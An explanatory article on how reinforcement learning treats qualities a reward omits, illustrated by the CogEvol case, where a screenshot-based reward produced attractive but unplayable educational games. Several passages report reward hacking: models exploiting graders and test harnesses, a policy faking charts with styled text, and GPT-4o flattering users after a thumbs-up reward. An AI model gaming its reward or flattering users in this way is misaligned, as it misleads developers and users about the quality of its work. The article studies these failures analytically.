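# What reinforcement learning does to qualities its reward leaves out, and whether reward or data limits post-training

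## What each training stage can and cannot see

*CogEvol* (2026), from CogEvol Inc. and Tsinghua University, describes a language model trained to write educational games. Its games came to look convincing in screenshots but didn't work when people tried to play them. The score used in training came from still images of the pages, and a game whose buttons do nothing can produce the same image as a game that works.

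Developers first train a base language model to predict text in a very large body of writing. All later training is called post-training. It consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The score is the reward, or more exactly a proxy reward, because it stands in for what the designers want, which it seldom covers fully. An omitted property is a quality that the designers care about but the reward does not depend on, such as playability in CogEvol's games. What happens to omitted properties depends first on what information enters at each stage.

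### Supervised fine-tuning copies the whole example

In SFT, developers pair each prompt with an output they consider good, and adjust the policy so that every token (a word or a fragment of one) of that output becomes more probable. CogEvol's developers used 53,687 such pairs. The outputs came from Google's Gemini models; most were slides, and the rest were interactive web pages.

SFT is best at teaching conventions, such as arbitrary field names, which a model cannot work out by reasoning but can learn from examples. Before SFT, the larger of CogEvol's two base models wrote slide files that parsed as valid data for 118 of 120 briefs. The slide renderer, under its strict rules, could display none of them because the model had made up its own field names.

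*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement learning method that CogEvol's developers later used, gives a single formula for both stages. Each update averages, over outputs and over the tokens in them, the quantity

c × ∇ log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where π is the policy, ∇ log π is the change to the model's parameters that makes the token more probable, and c is a coefficient that sets how hard to push and in which direction. In SFT, c equals 1 for every token of every example, and no reward appears anywhere. A token that states a correct date gets the same push as a token that picks a shade of blue.

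So the policy learns from everything in the examples that pass filtering, including features nobody chose. CogEvol's developers accepted a slide only if it rendered and a judge model that looked at it rated its content and layout well. None of these checks called for sparse slides, but the accepted slides averaged 14.4 elements, and 68.5% had 16 or fewer. The developers list this sparseness among the known biases of their data. The web pages were also skewed toward one type, with 69.8% simulations, 2.4% coding exercises, and none that used 3D graphics.

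If the examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly work, the policy learns to write things that mostly work, even if nobody has devised a test for working. But SFT doesn't show the policy which features of the examples matter, and it never penalizes an output. A method between SFT and reinforcement learning samples outputs from the model itself, keeps those with correct answers and fine-tunes on them. It reinforces every correct output equally and doesn't penalize the wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* found that full reinforcement learning, which also penalizes wrong answers, did better than this method on two mathematics benchmarks.

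### Reinforcement learning passes on what the reward distinguishes

The method from *DeepSeekMath* is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G outputs, and the reward gives each a score r. GRPO then turns each score into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The advantage takes the place of c. It is positive when an output scores above its group's average, and the update then makes all of the output's tokens more probable. When the output scores below the average, the advantage is negative and the tokens become less probable.

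Suppose that a policy writes four versions of a chemistry game, and that the reward comes from a screenshot. With made-up scores, the group might look like this:

| Output | Appearance | Playable? | Proxy reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | polished | yes | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.94 |
| B | identical to A | no | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.94 |
| C | plain | yes | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.47 |
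| D | cluttered | yes | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21. (*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, notes that the estimate depends on how the deviation is computed; dividing by three instead of four would shrink every advantage by the same factor.) A and B differ only in whether the game works, and they receive the same advantage. Training makes C less likely even though its game works, and makes B more likely even though its game doesn't. With the same policy, prompt and four outputs, if a program had operated the pages and the reward had given B a zero, the advantages would have been +1.37 for A, −1.37 for B, +0.34 for C and −0.34 for D.

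GRPO compares outputs only with others in the same group, so a score means little by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, points out that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias toward larger advantages in groups whose scores barely vary. If three outputs score 0.80 and one scores 0.82, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, nearly twice A's in the example above, even though A had a much clearer lead. So when all the pages in a group look about equally good, the small differences in looks still produce a full-sized update, while differences in playability produce none.

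If all the scores in a group are equal, the numerator is zero for every output and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which applies a GRPO variant to mathematics, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. When training on slides, CogEvol's developers added a random adjustment of up to 0.03 to the advantages so that tied scores would not stall the update. Because the adjustment is random, it adds no information about what the judge missed.

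The original form of GRPO also restrains the policy with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model produced by SFT. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and drew 64 outputs per prompt. CogEvol's developers set β to 0.001, used the policy at the start of each stage as the reference, and drew eight outputs per prompt.

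The penalty contains no information about quality, so a move towards working games is penalized as much as an equal move away from them. It protects omitted properties only by keeping the policy near its starting point, where it has roughly the qualities it began with. The strength of this protection depends on β. With the estimator in *DeepSeekMath*, a token whose probability has doubled relative to the reference model is pulled back with a strength of 0.5β. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0005, compared with a push of about 1 from an advantage of 1. Pushes on a feature with no bearing on the reward tend to cancel over many groups, so even this pull may steady such a feature, but it is very weak against pushes that keep going in the same direction.

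In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls the KL penalty practitioners' main tool against over-optimizing a reward. But *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty "to encourage exploration", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call tools while solving mathematics problems, also omits it. In those runs, GRPO still limits how far a single update can move a token's probability, but nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

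### What each kind of reward takes as input

A reward is a function, so it can depend only on its inputs. The kinds of reward in current use take quite different inputs.

A learned preference model takes the text of a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers train it on comparisons between outputs for the same prompt, so it imperfectly reproduces the preferences in those comparisons. Any quality of the text could in principle affect the score, because the model receives the whole text. Facts outside the text can't affect it, so the model can't verify that a cited source exists.

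An answer checker uses much less information. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The checker compares only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

A test suite runs a program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) observe that a program can meet its functional requirements and still have security flaws or be hard to understand. Some outputs, such as written descriptions of what code does, cannot be run. Developers often score these by their similarity to a reference text instead, and the survey finds that such scores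 capture shared wording more directly than correct meaning.

Answer checkers and test suites are verifiers. A verifier is any program or judge that decides whether an output meets a stated criterion. For open-ended writing, developers can give a judge the output and a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria to check one by one. A quality missing from the rubric adds nothing to the total score, even if it is obvious in the text.

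CogEvol's reward for web pages uses two vision-language judges, both of which work from a screenshot of the rendered page. One rates layout, readability and aesthetics. The other rates faithfulness to the instructions, teaching value and scientific correctness, and can also consult the page's source code with the styling removed. A screenshot is normally taken before anyone has pressed anything, so it doesn't show how the page responds.

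An executable probe tests the output by running it. CogEvol's developers eventually added one that opens each page in a browser, operates the controls and records what happens. The record shows whether a slider moves the pendulum, but not whether the page is attractive or explains the pendulum correctly.

A property missing from the judge's input cannot affect the score, and one that is present may still have little effect. CogEvol used a judge to rate the scientific correctness of 500 pages by an untuned 27-billion-parameter model, and 91% of them received the top mark, with a mean of 4.88 out of 5. After CogEvol rewrote the judge's instructions to describe each grade concretely, the mean fell to 3.54 and the share of top marks to 3%. Under the earlier instructions, correctness was nominally part of the reward but could not have changed an advantage for most pairs of outputs.

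The policy can also start producing outputs that the reward's checks do not cover. CogEvol's reward for slides included fixed geometric rules for charts, but during training the policy began to imitate charts with styled text, which those rules did not cover. The developers had to add a separate penalty for fake charts.

### Goodhart's law

The general form of the problem comes from economics. In a paper on British monetary policy for a 1975 conference, Charles Goodhart argued that a pattern seen in past data is likely to break down when policymakers start relying on it to steer the economy. Economists now call this Goodhart's law. A University of Cambridge page on the law explains that banks, for instance, can devise new kinds of financial asset that fall outside the definition the authorities have chosen to control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, building on earlier work by Hoskin,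 restated the law in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audits of British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes her version as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal under optimization. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects cases where the error raised the score. In the extremal variant, strong selection reaches cases unlike those where the proxy was seen to track the goal, and the relationship may no longer hold. In the causal variant, someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals causes the divergence.

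Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, illustrates the causal variant with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a preference model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. CogEvol's unplayable games are probably another example of the causal variant. Good looks and working controls go together on ordinary web pages because a careful author produces both, but the training targeted only the looks.

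Gao and colleagues did not expect the adversarial variant in their own experiments because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a score on purpose. That judgement is dated for current models, which Lambert describes as exploiting graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which is behavior that raises the proxy reward while lowering what the designers want.

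Lambert also distinguishes this from overfitting, a more familiar failure in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Developers catch overfitting by scoring the model on prompts kept out of training. The same check will not reveal damage to a property the reward omits, because the reward omits it on new prompts too. Detecting that damage requires a held-out measure, meaning a measure of something other than the reward that nobody uses as reward or to select training data.

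In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and validated nearly anything users told it. By Lambert's account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The offline benchmarks looked good, and users who tried the new version in a comparison preferred it. Expert testers said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery. It withdrew the update three days after release.

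## Why a quality left out of the reward tends to fall

If a working game and a broken one look the same in screenshots, a reward computed from those screenshots gives them the same advantage, so it does nothing to preserve playability. This alone doesn't explain why playability would fall, because a quality that doesn't affect the score could also stay the same or improve. The outcome depends on whether the outputs that score well have that quality.

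### Omission and the problems that resemble it

Describe each output by two things: a property u, such as whether a game works, and all its other features, s. The property u is an omitted property of the reward R if

R(s, u) = R(s, u′) for every s and every pair of values u and u′.

A reward omits a property if changing that property, with everything else held fixed, never changes the reward. The reward can still correlate with a property it omits. On ordinary web pages, for example, a score for appearance correlates with working controls, although it doesn't depend on them. An omission can also be partial. A reward based on a screenshot omits failures that leave the screenshot unchanged, but it does depend on a script error that blanks the whole page.

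Unplayable games can have other causes, which need other repairs. One is a reward that depends on the property but measures it wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The goal state has a large reward M, but after each visit the system must wait a long time before it can try again. The only way to the goal is through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. Suppose the designers, knowing that the intermediate state is useful, give it a reward of M/20 instead. The reward still covers every state, but one of its values is wrong. If the wait is long enough, the best policy under this reward stays in the intermediate state forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

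A model can also lose a skill through later training on another task. If developers teach a model to write working games and then train it only on making slides, the second stage changes the same parameters and may make the model worse at writing games, however good the reward for games was. Developers could detect this by testing the model's games before and after the slide stage. Putting games back into the training mix is a more natural fix than changing the reward.

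Finally, the base model may never have had the quality. CogEvol's larger base model, for example, wrote no displayable slides before SFT. A reward for displayable slides would have given every file a zero and produced no update, so a model like this needs to be trained on examples first.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied a similar omission in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It uses the example of the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to teach the basic skills on the test. Similarly, a factory worker paid a fixed sum per piece may produce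 more pieces of lower quality, or take poor care of a shared machine.

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer benefits from all of this effort but receives only noisy signals about it, and pays a wage that rises in proportion to those signals. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case in which a given amount of effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it for effort become harder to measure.

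A fixed wage makes sense only if a worker still does something useful without a bonus. A model meets this condition after SFT, because it already writes some working games before reinforcement learning. For such a model, a short run of reinforcement learning or a strong KL penalty is the counterpart of a weak incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, but this has no direct counterpart when a single policy must write the whole page.

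### When the unmentioned attributes reach their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a similar model for AI systems. The state of the world, s, has L attributes, and people want each to be higher. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The system then gradually changes the state, within the constraint, to raise the proxy as high as possible. According to Theorem 1, if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

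If an attribute missing from the proxy, say playability, is still above its minimum, lowering it slightly frees some of the shared resource, which can be used to improve looks a little. This raises the proxy score, because the proxy depends on looks and not on playability. The process therefore can't have reached the highest proxy score while playability is above its minimum.

The proof relies on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for a language model. One is that every attribute uses up part of a shared limit, so that reducing playability always leaves more room for the others. A policy usually writes within a maximum number of tokens, and code for the controls takes tokens that could go to decoration. But a policy that stays well below the maximum can add decoration without cutting the controls. If reducing playability leaves no more room for improving looks, the theorem doesn't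 imply that playability will fall.

The proof also requires the constraint to be the only link between the attributes. If broken code spoils the screenshot, looks and playability fall together, so training can't sacrifice playability to improve looks, which is the exchange the proof relies on.

For optimization to push an omitted quality to its minimum, the proxy must keep rising as each attribute it covers increases. If the score is capped, a page that has reached the cap gains nothing from more decoration, so playability can stay above its minimum.

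Optimization must run to the end. If developers stop training early, or a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, playability may fall only part of the way. The process must also converge. If the proxy can rise forever, the state may never settle, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

Even when the qualities left out of the reward fall, the outcome may be acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero. The reward is then highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total utility of 14.1.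 The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximizing the incomplete reward therefore loses almost a third of the possible utility, but it would still be an improvement if the starting point were low enough.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which total utility ends up below any chosen level. At least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum. Also, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the state either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, because further gains in looks add less and less utility for the resources they use, while losses in playability still matter.

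Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this problem. If the system must hold the missing attributes constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility rises. People can also revise the proxy at intervals so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources those attributes use. Utility then rises between revisions, provided that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision.

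### The covariance rule

Rewarding looks can also reduce playability even when the two don't compete for a shared resource. Elaborate graphics code might fail more often than plain code, so the best-looking pages a policy writes would also be the most likely to be broken.

Let π₀ be the policy before reinforcement learning, and consider the family of policies

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(λR(y)) / Z(λ)

where y is an output and Z(λ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the starting policy. As λ grows, probability moves towards outputs with higher reward. The family matters because its members are the exact solutions of a standard training problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that π_λ is the only policy that maximizes the mean reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from π₀.

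So λ is the inverse of the KL coefficient β. *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 would correspond to λ = 25, and CogEvol's 0.001 to λ = 1,000. These comparisons are rough because GRPO rescales the rewards and a training run may stop long before it reaches the solution.

Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating with respect to λ gives

d log π_λ(y) / dλ = R(y) − E_λ[R]

where E_λ means the average under the current policy. As in GRPO, what counts is an output's reward relative to the average. To find the effect on a property U, multiply both sides by U(y)π_λ(y) and add up over all outputs:

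d E_λ[U] / dλ = E_λ[UR] − E_λ[U] × E_λ[R] = Cov_λ(U, R)

The mean of U changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and R under the current policy. The mean therefore rises if outputs with more of U tend to score higher, even though the reward omits U, and falls if they tend to score lower. If the covariance is zero, the mean does not change for the moment.

When U is the reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so the mean reward never falls. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives that the KL divergence from the starting policy grows at a rate of λ times the same variance.

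For a property that an output either has or lacks, the covariance takes a simpler form. If a share p of the pages work, it equals

p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of working pages − mean reward of broken pages)

So the working share falls exactly when broken pages score higher on average.

Several recent papers use forms of this rule. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on training one model to match another, proves it for the choice of a single token. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on why training from human preferences can make models more flattering, gives the total change instead of the rate: the mean of U under π_λ minus its mean under π₀ equals the covariance of U and exp(λR) under π₀, divided by Z(λ). *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) applies the same identity to the true reward. The identity requires samples only from the starting policy, so developers could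 in principle estimate the change before training. For large λ, however, a few very high-scoring samples would dominate the estimate.

### Three kinds of page

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of page, and the reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how the page looks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Page | Look | Share at λ = 0 | Share at λ = 5 | Share at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
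| Plain, working | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Attractive, working | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Striking, broken | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| All working pages | | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Mean look | | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

At the start, working pages average 0.53 on look and broken pages score 1.0. The covariance between working and look is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.53 − 1.0), or about −0.04, so the share of working pages starts to fall immediately. It drops from 0.90 to 0.58 at λ = 5 and to 0.30 at λ = 10. Over the same range, the mean look, which is what the reward measures, rises from 0.58 to 0.83 and then to 0.94.

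Now suppose a program operates each page and broken pages get zero reward. At λ = 5, more than 99% of pages work. The mean look is 0.72 instead of 0.83, because the policy can no longer raise its score with striking pages that don't work.

The formula for π_λ multiplies the probability of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so among pages that look equally good, the proportion that work never changes. If that proportion is the same for better-looking and worse-looking pages, playability stays constant throughout training. Otherwise, as λ grows without limit, the policy's probability concentrates on the best-looking pages, and playability approaches the proportion of the starting policy's best-looking pages that work.

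The main reason to expect an omitted quality to fall under strong optimization is that it survives only if the very highest-scoring outputs happen to have it. Suppose a policy is rewarded only for how good its pages look. The best-looking page it can write looks at least as good as its best-looking working page. If it looks strictly better, strong optimization eventually drives the share of working pages to zero.

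Real training only approximates this family of policies, because updates come from small samples and a neural network can't adjust the probability of one output without affecting similar ones. A network might learn a general habit that makes working pages more or less likely at every level of look, which π_λ can't do.

### When an early gain reverses

The covariance can change sign as the policy changes. Suppose 40% of the starting policy's pages are ugly and broken, with a look of 0.2, 50% are attractive and working, with a look of 0.8, and 10% are striking but broken, with a look of 1.0. The broken pages have a mean look of 0.36, so rewarding looks at first makes the policy write more working pages. Their share rises from 0.50 to 0.67 at about λ = 3.1. By then most of the ugly pages have gone, and the remaining broken pages look as good on average as the working ones. After that the working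 share falls, reaching 0.40 at λ = 10. Someone who tested playability only at λ = 3 would have had reason to think that rewarding looks was enough.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain such reversals geometrically. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the point starts inside the solid, and the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the point reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction and has to slide along the face, which may lower the true reward.

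With the three shares just given, the solid is a triangle. Moving straight towards better looks raises the share of working pages from 0.50 to 0.61, and by then no ugly pages remain. After that, looks can improve only by replacing attractive working pages with striking broken ones.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated networks of states, using proxies at various angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, the proxy was often close enough to the true reward that optimizing the proxy kept improving both. The percentage depends on which environments and proxies they chose, so it doesn't predict how often the same thing happens in language models. Gao and colleagues have measured similar rises and falls in language models.

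If designers can put an upper limit on the angle, they can also calculate a safe point at which to stop. Training ends when the proxy reward gained from each further unit of movement drops below a threshold set by the angle. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

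### Why no omission is safe for every policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that designers can rarely leave a quality out of the reward without risk. In the paper, two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the mean of one reward and lower the mean of the other. They are unhackable if raising one never lowers the other within that set.

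They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

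A language model, however, assigns probabilities to its outputs, which makes it much rarer that a quality can be safely left out of the reward. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where the probabilities can change slightly in every direction. On such a set, two rewards that each score some policies higher than others are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically.

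A proxy that ranks every output correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose that a bad, a middling and a good output have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that a proxy scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always writes the middling output has a mean proxy score of 0.9 and a mean true value of 0.5. A policy that writes the good output 70% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time has a mean of 0.7 on both. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy score despite its lower true value.

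The condition fails more directly when the reward omits a property that designers care about. For example, if two pages look the same but only one works, they get the same score even though the working one is worth more. The proxy and the true reward therefore can't rank all policies identically, so the pair is hackable. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets.

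With a finite set of policies, by contrast, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without being constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) all lie on one line. A finite set describes reinforcement learning poorly, because training adjusts probabilities continuously, but it reasonably describes a developer choosing among a few finished models. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that a particular screenshot score is one.

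These results concern what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They call their definition "arguably too strict." It counts pairs of policies that training would almost never visit, as well as cases nobody would worry about, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change while scoring badly at the dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to post-training. The proxy and the true reward must correlate under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs only when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than that base policy. In the example with three kinds of page, suppose that a working page's true value equals its score for look and a broken page's true value is zero. The mean true value starts at 0.48, rises to 0.49 at λ = 1, then falls to 0.42 at λ = 5 and 0.23 at λ = 10. The proxy is hackable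 in the strict sense from the beginning, but under the *Correlated Proxies* definition hacking starts only after λ = 2, when the mean true value drops below 0.48.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Whether a wrong reward does damage also depends on how the training algorithm responds to it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how they affect the growth of the true reward. They analyze policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a simple form of policy and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. If the outputs share no features, the number that determines an output's probability, called its logit, grows at the rate

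π(y) × (R(y) − mean reward)

The difference in brackets also drives the covariance rule. Multiplying it by π(y) is new here, and slows the growth of rare outputs. With the three kinds of page above, attractive working pages start with a push of 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066 and striking broken pages with 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, although the broken pages score higher. The broken pages catch up later, because the advantage of attractive working pages shrinks to zero as the mean score for looks approaches 0.8.

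Some errors in the reward therefore hardly matter. Training generally makes an output less likely if it scores below the initial average, so its exact score makes little difference unless it was really one of the best outputs. A reward based on screenshots usually does no damage when it misses the dead buttons on an ugly page, because the page already scores low for being ugly.

Errors on very rare outputs are also benign, but only for a limited amount of training. Suppose that striking broken pages start at 0.1% instead of 10%, and attractive working pages at 39.9%. Under π_λ the broken share is only 1.8% at λ = 10, but it reaches 12% at λ = 20 and 98% at λ = 50. In practice sampling adds some protection, because the policy can't learn from a broken page's high score until it samples one, and at the start a group of eight outputs would include such a page less than 1% of the time.

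An error in the reward can also speed up learning. If a mediocre output is much more common at the start than the best one, the policy can first concentrate on the mediocre output and then take an extremely long time to leave it, even when the reward is accurate. Shang and colleagues prove that a proxy reward that wrongly scores the mediocre output very low can avoid this delay, and that the time saved can be arbitrarily large. In their simulations, the best output earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When they lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy went directly to the best output.

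They tried a practical version by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO on prompts that each set two constraints, such as beginning the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met. The other gave one point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included runs in which partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

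These findings suggest that leaving something out of a reward isn't always harmful, and that leaving out partial credit can be the better design. But they give little reason to think it is harmless to leave out whether a game is broken. The helpful errors withhold reward from mediocre outputs, whereas a reward that doesn't penalize a defect gives too much to outputs that have it. When those outputs also look good, they score above average, and the error is harmless only while such outputs are rare.

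It is also hard to predict how much harm a reward's errors will do. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and tested how well a reward model's accuracy at ranking outputs predicted the improvement in true reward. They simulated the true reward with a separate reward model. Accuracy was usually a better predictor when they ignored ranking errors that are probably harmless according to their theory, but the correlation still stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

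## A controlled case: games scored from screenshots

Theory can't predict how far a particular quality will fall, so it helps to train the same model twice and change only the reward. *CogEvol*, published in August 2026, includes such a test. The developers ran it after their first reward for web pages, which rated only still images, made the model's games worse.

### Training and scoring

The developers trained two models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Both went through SFT on slides and pages, then reinforcement learning on slides, then on interactive pages. Each reinforcement learning stage ran for 250 rounds of eight prompts.

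To test the pages, the developers built HTML-500, a benchmark of 500 requests. The requests are for 197 simulations, 133 structured learning pages, 72 diagrams, 60 games, 20 3D visualizations and 18 coding exercises. Each model writes one page per request, and a program operates the page. A page that fails outright, for instance because none of its controls do anything, scores zero. The others get a score from 0 to 100 that combines looks, content and how well the controls respond. The developers adopted this scoring when they repaired the reward, and rescored earlier models with it.

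The slide stage eventually raised the slide score, also out of 100, from 70.8 to 76.8 for the smaller model and from 79.5 to 84.8 for the larger one. The reward combined a judge's rating of content with fixed rules for layout, but a bug initially made the rules too weak to protect layout quality. At the worst point, content had gained 0.46 on a five-point scale while layout had lost 0.31, and 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. Content and layout ratings rose together only after the developers fixed the bug.

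### More game prompts, worse games

The developers first tried to improve the smaller model's pages by changing the training prompts. One run used prompts on which earlier models had failed. A second gave extra weight to weak page types, and raised scores on coding exercises by 9.8 points and on 3D pages by 5.1. A bug in the test program had inflated the gains by sending models a general template instead of the user's topic. Fixing it cut the combined gain of the two runs from 11.6 points to 4.8.

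In the third run, games made up a third of the training batch, the largest share of any type. The score for games fell by 12.1 points, while every other type with extra weight improved. In the first run, which included few games, the score for games did not change.

Unlike SFT examples, game prompts don't include a good game for the policy to imitate. Adding them only increases the reward's influence on how the policy writes games, so if the reward favored broken games, the extra prompts would make the policy's games worse. But the first and third runs also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding game prompts.

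When the developers examined the reward, they traced the problem to its reliance on still images.

### Changing only the reward

The developers then added their executable probe to the reward, along with a hard-fail gate that sets the whole reward to zero if the page doesn't respond at all or shows a blank canvas. They repeated the training from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule. They reported that games gained 5.8 points instead of losing 12.1.

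These changes don't quite match the scores given elsewhere in *CogEvol*. The smaller model scored 48.0 on games before the page stage and 54.5 after training with the new reward, a gain of 6.5. The version trained with the old reward scored 37.3, a loss of 10.7. *CogEvol* doesn't explain the mismatch, but it barely affects the comparison between the two trained versions, which are 17.2 points apart by the published scores and 17.9 by the stated changes.

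The developers also report that the overall page score rose from 54.2 before training with the new reward to 61.7 after it. They give no overall page score for the smaller model under the old reward, which had also improved several page types, so the 7.5-point gain can't all be attributed to the new reward. Games contributed only about 0.8 points of the gain, because they make up 12% of the benchmark.

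The developers changed several parts of the reward at once, although they describe it as the only variable. They added the probe and the gate together. The new procedure also presses a page's start button before taking the screenshot, so the judges of looks and content may have seen different images than before. The test therefore can't show which of these changes saved the games.

### The larger model

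The developers had also trained the 27-billion-parameter model with the old reward before they found the problem. They later trained it again with the same recipe and the new reward. The table gives the scores for both sizes, all under the new scoring. "Before" refers to the models between the slide stage and the page stage.

| Page type | Pages | 4B before | 4B new reward | 27B before | 27B old reward | 27B new reward |
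|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 197 | 55.4 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Learning pages | 133 | 54.7 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| Diagrams | 72 | 59.5 | 67.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Games | 60 | 48.0 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| 3D | 20 | 37.4 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 64.8 |
| Code | 18 | 54.7 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
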